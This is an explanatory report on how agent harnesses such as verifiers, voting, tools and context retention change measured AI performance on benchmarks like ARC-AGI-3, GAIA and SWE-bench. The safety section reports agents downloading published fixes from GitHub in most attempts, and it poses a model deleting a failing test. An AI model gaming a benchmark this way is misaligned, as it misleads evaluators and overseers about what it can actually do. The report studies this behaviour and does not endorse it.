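A developer who tests only the whole task sees almost no successes as the model's reliability per step climbs towards 90%, then a sharp rise between 95% and 99%. The system seems to acquire a new capability suddenly, although the primitive ability behind it has improved smoothly. Conversely, a developer who tests only single steps may dismiss an improvement from 99% to 99.9% as trivial, although it cuts the system's failure rate over 50 steps from 39% to 5%.

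If p is the success rate per step and is close to 1, the system has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. That is roughly 69 steps at 99% and 690 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task ten times longer.

The formula can be too pessimistic because it treats every error as fatal. An agent that searches for the wrong word while looking for a login fault can search again. Some steps also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) challenges the use of pⁿ for text generation on these grounds and focuses on errors at a few key tokens. If only five of the 50 steps carry any real risk, n is effectively 5.

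It can also be too optimistic, because p may fall as the task goes on. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a model's outputs become less reliable as its context fills with earlier steps. A success rate from short tests would then overstate the model's success rate at step 40.

### Catching errors before they spread

Now give the harness a verifier that checks each step, and let it retry once when a check fails. The model still succeeds on 90% of first tries. The verifier catches 90% of the failures, and the retry succeeds 90% of the time, so the success rate per step is

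0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.981

Over 50 steps, that raises the success rate from 0.5% to about 38% (0.981⁵⁰) without changing the model's weights. If the required success rate is 30%, the system has the capability but the model alone doesn't.

Unlimited retries raise the figure only to 58%, because the verifier misses one failure in ten and later steps build on those mistakes. Iyengar's ceiling applies at each step, limiting the success rate per step to 0.9/0.91, or 98.9%. If the verifier missed only one failure in a hundred, the system with unlimited retries would complete the 50 steps about 95% of the time.

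The calculation assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. But a step may fail because it is hard or because the prompt is misleading, and the retry uses the same prompt. If retries succeed only half the time, the system completes the 50 steps in 6% of cases instead of 38%. One way to make the second attempt different is to add the error message to the prompt, as coding agents do.

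Retrying also requires that the harness can undo the step. It can restore a file after a bad edit, but it can't take back an email.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues took error correction much further, without a verifier. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models of the time reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

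Each move had its own model call. The prompt contained a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position after it. The harness passed both to the next call and left out the earlier history, so the context stayed short.

For each move, the harness sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose that only two answers compete, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer gets k votes ahead, there is a mirror image in which the wrong answer does. The winning answer has exactly k more votes than the losing one, so the odds in favour of the right answer are pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, and it wins with probability

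pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.9 and k = 3, the formula gives a success rate of 99.86% per step and 93% over 50 steps. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, sampling once per move would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of no errors at all.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps grows as s × ln s. This requires dividing the task into small steps. If each call produced a long run of moves, two samples would have to agree on every move to count as votes for the same answer, and the computation would grow exponentially with the length of the run.

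The harness also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and sampled again. A less strict program could have recovered the move from many of these answers, but the error rate rose to about one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, and bad formatting often came with muddled reasoning. Discarding these answers barely changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which can lead the vote to choose a wrong move.

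The system made every move correctly with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The first three rounds of voting settled most moves, though one took 18 for no obvious reason.

Several features of the task made this possible. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to apply it. A short description of the disks contained everything relevant to a move. Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so the harness could count votes by exact match. The moves were similar, so the team could estimate the error rate from a sample and choose k before paying for the full run. The errors were also nearly independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times.

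A login fault has hardly any of these features. Nobody knows in advance how many steps the repair will take, two good corrections rarely match word for word, and finding the faulty line takes most of the effort. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they left for later. They have tried a more general version, in which models also propose and vote on ways to divide the task, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They consider it an open question whether most important problems can be divided this way.

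A short program can solve the puzzle perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues accept, but they wanted to know whether a system built on language models could stay accurate over a very long task. Their result is strong on that narrower question. It shows that the harness can make a system reliable when the model is already right most of the time at each step. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps.

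### Tools that supply what the model lacks

A model lacks some things that no amount of sampling or checking will produce. Today's date is one example, because the weights were fixed before today, but a calendar tool can supply it in one request. A model also needs something outside itself to send an email, however capable it is. A calculator is different, because a better model might do the arithmetic correctly without one.

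*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of such gains. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement without the tool. One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

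The figure is rough and old. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. The gain also applies only to tasks that the tools suit, whereas more training tends to help with almost everything. Toolformer's weights did change, because it needed some fine-tuning, equal to about 0.1% of its original training, before it could use its tools.

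That fine-tuning shows that a tool helps only if the model can recognise when to use it, write a correct request and make sense of the result. These are primitive abilities too. Davidson and colleagues note that many such additions become effective only once models are large enough, and cite Toolformer as an example. A tool that didn't help one model may therefore help its successor a lot.

### Missing verifiers and shared errors

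Without a verifier, a harness needs another way to choose among its samples. The simplest is voting, which means taking the most common answer. Bay and Yearick point out that if the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples only makes it more certain to win. In the MATH data that Iyengar used, 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a right answer for 98% of the problems, but the share solved by voting levelled off at about 43%. Some of the 98% is probably luck, since 10,000 guesses at a short numerical answer will sometimes hit it. Even so, the harness often had the right answer among its samples and no way to identify it.

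Using other models as verifiers doesn't reliably fix this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight models that had each judged more than 11,000 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. At least six of the eight accepted a third of those answers. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine judgements raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

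Voting across different models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

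In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) derives a limit on the accuracy of systems that always output an answer one of their models gave. Such a system can't be right when all its models are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models on MATH-500 and found that all of them missed the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice what you would expect from the correlations between pairs of models. However, this estimate is based on only 17 problems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

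Getting close to the limit is also hard. On a separate set of questions, Chen tried four ways of choosing which of 15 models should answer, and none did much better than always using the best model. When GPT-5-mini chose, it picked the same model every time.

Chen's limit applies to systems that select from finished answers. A harness that divides a problem into smaller ones, or runs a search, can reach an answer that none of its models gave when asked directly. But these methods still leave some problems unsolved. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems, with many different models and harnesses, on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified and found 26 that none of them solved. Anthropic warns that a task nobody ever passes is often broken, so some of those 26 may have no solution that the tests would accept.

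## How far does the harness change what the same model scores?

Testers can measure what a harness adds by keeping the model's weights fixed, changing the harness and comparing the scores. In published tests, the difference ranges from nothing to 80 percentage points. Readers can trace much of this variation to causes such as a harness that deletes text the model needs, tools that differ between harnesses, or luck in a single run.

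### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success, by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

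GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished a full-length Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, which it writes before replying. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

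OpenAI then ran the games with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the context, and the other compacts a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The 38.3% comes from using both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI was also measuring its own product.

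In September 2026 ARC Prize itself tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on a separate set of games called Semi-Private, using two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the context features that the model's developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

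| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

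ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At max effort, the comparison is 62.7% against 98.6%.

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rises from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, although it oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The Provider Adapter scores are all close to 100%, so we can't tell whether extra reasoning helps in that harness. The gap between the harnesses shrinks from 80 points at low effort to 36 at max, but because of this ceiling effect, we can't conclude that more reasoning makes retained context less useful.

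The better harness was also cheaper at every effort level, presumably because Astra didn't have to repeat its earlier thinking. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

In OpenAI's interpretation, the generic harness hid an ability the model already had. The main argument for this is that the two settings only preserve what the model has already seen or written, and supply no hints about the games and no tool that could solve them. OpenAI concludes that benchmarks measure settings, harness design and prompts along with the model, and recommends tests that match how people use its products.

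ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things, and it will publish both scores. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, where each model has to choose what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

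These views are compatible, because keeping good notes is also an ability. Astra has it to some extent, and invented a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. But a product that retains Astra's reasoning doesn't depend on that ability, so the Provider Adapter score is a better guide to how Astra will perform there. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, though the same harness may not be equally fair to every model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and a model trained differently might lose less when a harness deletes that reasoning.

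ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs that handled combat and predicted the paths of moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such help.

### Three harnesses on general questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared harnesses in a preregistered experiment, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. To answer GAIA's questions, a general assistant must browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three harnesses. The first, ReAct, is a plain agent loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, acts and then reviews the answer, which it can send back for more work. In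 planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The figures below are each model's share of correct attempts on the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2. Attempts that ended in a software error count as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
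| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Planner-then-executor was the best harness for Gemini and GPT-5.5 and the worst for Haiku. The harness's effect varies between models by more than chance can explain.

Starace's headline result is a gap of 28 points for Opus, twice the 14 points in the table. The larger figure excludes attempts in which Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. This fault affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the two harnesses with a planner. Without those attempts, Opus scores 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. However, the fault tended to occur after the harness had cleared earlier web addresses from the context, which suggests that the affected attempts were long, and so probably on harder questions. If so, excluding them inflates the scores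 of the harnesses with a planner, and the true gap is between 14 and 28 points.

The tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure. Their scores differ by 4 points for Opus (about 1 point without the faulty attempts), 20 for Haiku and 11 for Gemini.

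Starace had also planned to let the models reason before answering, but switched this off to control costs. A separate planning step may partly replace a model's own reasoning, so the benefit could be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on. The answers to these GAIA questions are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

The harnesses changed the model's behaviour as well as its scores. At Level 2, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. When a tool returned an error, 38% of ReAct attempts still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Starace suggests that a reviewer may catch the error, or that a written plan may remain intact despite it, but did not test either explanation.

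### Coding agents

Researchers have studied coding agents the most, and the results seem to conflict. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, reports that changing the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest single influence on overall performance. But these figures are the largest differences, and the post doesn't compare them with the variation between repeat runs of the same harness.

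Epoch also upgraded its own test in February 2026, changing the harness, the computer environments and the token limits. The models it retested scored significantly higher, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Because all three changed together, we can't tell how much the harness contributed. Plotting the old and new scores on one line would make the upgrade look like progress in the models, which is presumably why Epoch's chart now leaves out the old scores by default.

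*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller differences in scores. It tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. For each model, the pass rates in any two harnesses differed by between 0 and 8 percentage points. Each task was worth 2 points, and only the 8-point gap came close to statistical significance.

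The difference in token use was far larger. OpenCode's recorded token use per solved task was about 40 times Goose's, but this ratio is doubtful because Goose's figure probably leaves out most of the text that a harness resends with each call. For one of the models, Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, and the resent conversation and tool descriptions alone should take more than that. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose itself reported, while for the other harnesses they added up prompt, output and cached tokens.

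Their study has other weaknesses. They ran each combination of model and harness once, and limited Goose and OpenHands-SDK, but not OpenCode, to 40 turns. Two of their tables also give slightly different numbers of solved tasks.

### Does changing the harness matter more than trying again?

An agent may fix a login fault in one run and fail in the next, even with the same model and harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of repeating a run unchanged. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the very small mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another.

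| Change between two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| None (same model, same harness) | 13% |
| Different harness, same model | 13% |
| Different model, same harness | 26% |

Changing the harness altered no more results than rerunning the tasks with the same harness. Four of the models also attempted 445 other tasks, and their scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Claude Code begins each call with about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

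There were exceptions. With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. A likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when an answer reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase could be due to chance. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

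Liu and Han's study is the best designed of the coding studies, but its 45-task set is so small that a real difference of 13 points would go unnoticed about half the time. On the larger set, most of the comparisons for a single model rule out a difference of more than 5 points, but few rule out one of 2 or 3. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe the benchmark as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects, which may not demand much of a harness. All three harnesses are also mature products that let the model read files and run commands. Because Liu and Han compared only good harnesses, their results don't contradict the large difference in scores between an agent and a bare model that can't open a file.

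The harness may matter more on tasks that demand more investigation. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models search and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much in the harness built for them, such as Claude Code, as in a generic one, and score noticeably higher. Liu and Han saw no such advantage on their hard tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

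The harness can also make a large difference when context is short. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The first kept the full conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or made no progress. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the same model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the first configuration and 72 in the second. Three other models also did better in the second. Current models have much larger windows, but long tasks can fill those too. As with ARC-AGI-3, much of the difference probably came from how well the harness preserved the model's earlier work.

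A very low score may also result from a poor connection between the harness and the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Five agents, one model

Two harnesses could have equal scores and still solve different problems. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five leading open-source coding agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 issues from a version of SWE-bench. The best agent solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all five. They conclude that the best agent missed 37 issues that the same model could solve in another harness.

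However, the combined total would also grow if the same agent made five attempts, for the reasons behind the coverage formula. Liu and Han's results give a rough idea of how much. If repeating the best agent changed the result on 13% of the issues, or 39, about half of those would go from fail to pass. One repeat would add about 20 issues to the 147, and three more repeats would add others. Chance could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the 37 extra issues. Hao and colleagues don't compare the combined total with repeats of one agent, so the share due to chance is unknown.

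Liu and Han looked for tasks on which particular harnesses reliably do better. Using two models, they compared pairs of harnesses on hard tasks over two runs and counted the cases where exactly one harness in the pair solved the task in each run. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7. That is about what chance would produce, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

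The main experiment in *ReCreate* is better evidence that a harness can be improved. Claude Opus 4.5 analyzed records of successes and failures by a smaller model, gpt-5-mini, then rewrote the smaller model's prompts, tools and stored notes. With these changes, gpt-5-mini averaged 66% over thirteen sets of tasks, compared with 60% using the best human-designed harness. The gain was less than 2 points on the two sets of software repairs, but more than 12 points on exercises with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

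Some of that gain may come from knowledge that Opus wrote into the prompts and notes, rather than from better organisation. When gpt-5-mini rewrote its own harness, it failed to beat the human-designed harnesses in most areas, which suggests that a harness can give a weaker model some of a stronger model's ability.

### Do stronger models need less harness?

Anthropic's engineers dropped their context resets when a newer Claude no longer needed them. If this is typical, harness effects should shrink as models improve, and today's tests would become a better guide to future systems.

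Results on SWE-bench Verified offer some support for the view, which Epoch AI also holds, that harnesses matter most for weaker models. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation. In Liu and Han's tests on the larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93% and 95% in all three harnesses, while the two weaker Qwen models varied more. With an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, removing the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code changed the result on the hard tasks by no more than one task.

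Another ceiling effect explains part of this pattern. A model that already passes 95% of the tasks can't gain more than 5 percentage points from any harness. The differences between harnesses are small for Opus 5.5 here, but they might be larger on harder tasks.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the harness and concluded that the data contradicted this. On the easier questions, with the faulty attempts left out, the gap between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. But most of the gap for Opus comes from the comparison with ReAct, which had different tools. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, Haiku's scores differed by 20 points, Sonnet's by 2 and Opus's by 4, which fits the prediction better. The 11-point difference for Gemini, one of the strongest models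 in the study, doesn't fit it.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest evidence against the idea that the harness generally matters less as models get stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points from retained reasoning and compaction, and the much stronger Astra gained 36 at max effort. The two tests used different games, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but they don't suggest that the stronger model benefited less from keeping its earlier reasoning.

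Training may also tie models to particular harnesses. Liu and Han cite a finding by Thangarajah and colleagues that models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest that a company such as Anthropic can train its model inside its own harness and adjust the harness to suit the model. They expect harnesses to stay important or become more so, but present this as a personal view.

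How much the harness changes a model's score probably depends on what the harness does. Prompts that remind a model to plan, or resets that correct a bad habit, become unnecessary when the model plans well and avoids the habit without help. But even a better model still needs the harness to supply a customer's files, the moves already made in a new game, or permission to run code. A stronger model may benefit more from these than a weaker one, as stronger models did from the tools in Toolformer.

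Models respond differently to the harness, which also makes their rankings unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports results for several harnesses. On most of the leaderboard's benchmarks, changing the harness substantially changed the order of the models. But another study, which Starace attributes to Ndzomga, covered 33 harnesses and found that rankings stayed stable even where scores changed.

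Gundlach and colleagues also found that the harness explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the model did. This seems to contradict Liu and Han, but the harnesses on the leaderboard differ more from one another. Most comparisons are between a harness written for one benchmark and a general one in which the model takes every action by writing Python. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised harnesses may suit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

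### Measuring a harness in training compute

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, the measure behind the Toolformer figure, to put all such improvements on one scale. Suppose f(C) is the score of a bare model whose training used an amount of computing power C. A harness raises the score of a model trained with C₀ to s. The gain is then

C₁ / C₀, where f(C₁) = s

C₁ is the computing power needed to train a bare model that scores as well as the smaller model does in the harness. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of LATS, an agent harness from 2023 with an estimated gain of about 10. For some other techniques, the estimates approached 100.

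The measure made sense when people judged progress largely by the size of training runs. It showed that a model could improve a great deal after training, at little cost. But calculating it requires the curve f, which means testing similar bare models of many sizes on the same tasks. Some scores have no equivalent training run, because a bare model can't edit a file however much it is trained.

Later results also make it hard to describe a harness's effect with a single number. In Starace's experiment, which kept the tools and questions the same, replacing Planner-Actor-Rater with planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 20. The gain from that change would be greater than 1 for Gemini and less than 1 for Haiku.

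Gundlach and colleagues instead measure the cost of running the system. In the most extreme cases, moving from the general harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold per year, so this saving equals about two years of progress. The saving is not comparable with LATS's gain of 10, which refers to training cost.

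### Safety scores and what agents do

A harness could also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety under scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), the largest study of this that Starace describes, covers 62,808 test results from six leading models in four configurations. According to Starace's summary, the harness had only a small effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. So if a bare model picks from a list of answers and an agent writes its own, a difference in their safety scores may come from the format rather than the harness.

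The result is reassuring only if the tests measure the behaviour that matters. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* casts doubt on whether tests that only ask questions do this. A model asked whether it would delete a failing test reads one short question. An agent might face the same choice after forty steps, with an error message and a request to finish the job in its context, and a tool that can delete files. If a safety benchmark asks for answers in every configuration, stable scores show that the harness doesn't change the answers much, but not that the answers predict what an agent would do.

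Permissions can matter a lot, as Liu and Han found in their early runs. Their agents had web access, and in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Whether downloading the fix counts as cheating depends on what the instructions allowed, but neither a bare model nor the same agents offline could have done it, whatever their tendencies.

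Nobody asked the models in this example beforehand what they would do, so it doesn't prove the argument about questionnaires. A direct test would be to ask a model what it would do in a situation, then place the same model in that situation in several harnesses and count how often its actions match its answer.

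## Can a system's performance be calculated from tests of its parts?

A developer with one model and five optional components can build 32 different systems, since each component can be included or left out. With ten components, the developer can build 1,024. Testing every combination soon becomes too expensive, so it would help if the developer could test each component separately and add up the results.

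This works if the additive hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that a system's score is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each component it contains:

f(S) = c + Σ wᵢ, summed over every component i in S

Here S is the set of components in the system, c is the score with none of them, and wᵢ is the amount component i adds, which can be negative. The important assumption is that wᵢ stays the same whatever else the system contains.

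### Two components, worked by hand

Suppose a developer can give an agent that repairs login faults a search tool, a test runner, both or neither.

| Components | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Search only | 40% |
| Test runner only | 15% |
| Both | 65% |

Separately, search adds 30 points and the test runner adds 5, so the additive forecast for both is 10 + 30 + 5 = 45%. The actual figure is 65%. The difference is the interaction effect:

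65 − 40 − 15 + 10 = 20 points

Running the tests does little for an agent that can't find the faulty file, and a lot for one that can.

A component's main effect is the average change it makes over all combinations of the other components. Search adds 30 points without the test runner and 50 with it, so its main effect is 40. The test runner adds 5 points without search and 25 with it, so its main effect is 15.

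The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Imagine adding the components one at a time and noting how much the score changes as each one arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order. For n components,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S are added before i. With two components, the Shapley values equal the main effects, 40 and 15, but the two measures can differ when there are three or more.

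Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 55 points, so they can make any system look additive. They divide the 20-point interaction equally between search and the test runner. Removing the test runner from the full system lowers performance by 25 points, although its Shapley value is 15.

Whether the effects of components add also depends on the scale used to measure them. In a chain of independent steps, success rates multiply, so their logarithms add. If two components each raise a score from 10% to 60% on their own, they can't both add 50 points when combined, because the total would be 110%.

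### All 32 combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. All but the tools were short blocks of instructions in the prompt. The memory component, for instance, was an instruction to keep track of what the model had found. The tools let the model search, look up keywords and submit a final answer.

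The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, and allowed at most four steps per question. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on more than one fact. Liu scored each answer by F1, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

Over ten runs of 100 questions, the system scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. Tools alone did better in eight of the ten runs. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. Liu calls any case where adding a component lowers the score "cross-component interference".

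The best combination was different on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Tools with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of 100 problems, compared with 22% for tools alone and 24% for all five components. Reflection had a Shapley value of 0.004 on HotpotQA and 0.065 on GSM8K, while planning had a negative value on both.

Liu also reports that in every setting tested, some smaller set of components matched or beat the full set. The highest of 31 noisy scores will usually beat one other noisy score even if the components make no difference, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The ten-run comparison is more convincing. It is still statistically significant, though only just, without the run that first suggested it.

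### A good additive fit, and effects that change sign

Liu fitted the additive formula to the 32 HotpotQA scores from one run, and it accounted for 91.6% of the variation between them (R² = 0.916). When Liu predicted each score from a fit to the other 31, R² was still 0.872. Adding a term for every pair of components raised R² for the full fit to 0.937 but lowered it for left-out combinations to 0.748, because 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten more terms. Liu concludes that interference is mostly additive and that developers can assess components independently.

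Yet in the same run, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.09 when added to tools, planning and reflection. An additive formula assigns each component a single effect, so it can't describe both changes.

Both findings can hold because the effect of tools is much larger than the other effects. The 16 combinations with tools averaged 0.204, and the 16 without averaged 0.043. Liu's published scores imply that whether a system has tools accounts for 86% of the variation across all 32 combinations. Among the 16 with tools, which are the ones a developer would consider using, an additive formula accounts for only about 37% of the variation.

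Some of the large effect comes from how Liu defined the components. The tools included the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges, so a model without them might reach the correct answer but have no proper way to submit it. On GSM8K, the Shapley values add up to 0.24, the score of the full set, so the bare system must have scored zero.

Liu's R² also doesn't measure how well tests of the parts predict the whole, because the formula was fitted to scores of whole systems. A forecast from the parts can use only the bare score and the change that each component makes alone. For the full set on HotpotQA, in the order baseline, tools, reasoning, memory, reflection and planning, the forecast is

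0.047 + 0.237 + 0.052 + 0.028 + 0.003 − 0.037 = 0.330

The actual score in that run was 0.210. The score for tools alone was unusually high in that run, but replacing it with the ten-run average only lowers the additive forecast to 0.279, still far above the full set's average of 0.177. For Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, the same calculation gives a forecast that is too low, 0.333 compared with an actual score of 0.372.

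### How much of the interaction is noise?

Liu repeated some of the combinations ten times, and several results changed a lot.

| Components | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| Tools, planning, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 |

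The combination of tools, planning, reasoning and reflection ranked third of the 32 in the single run, but last of the 11 for which Liu lists ten-run averages. Structured reasoning's gain of 0.09 depends on that single high score, so the gain may be mostly luck.

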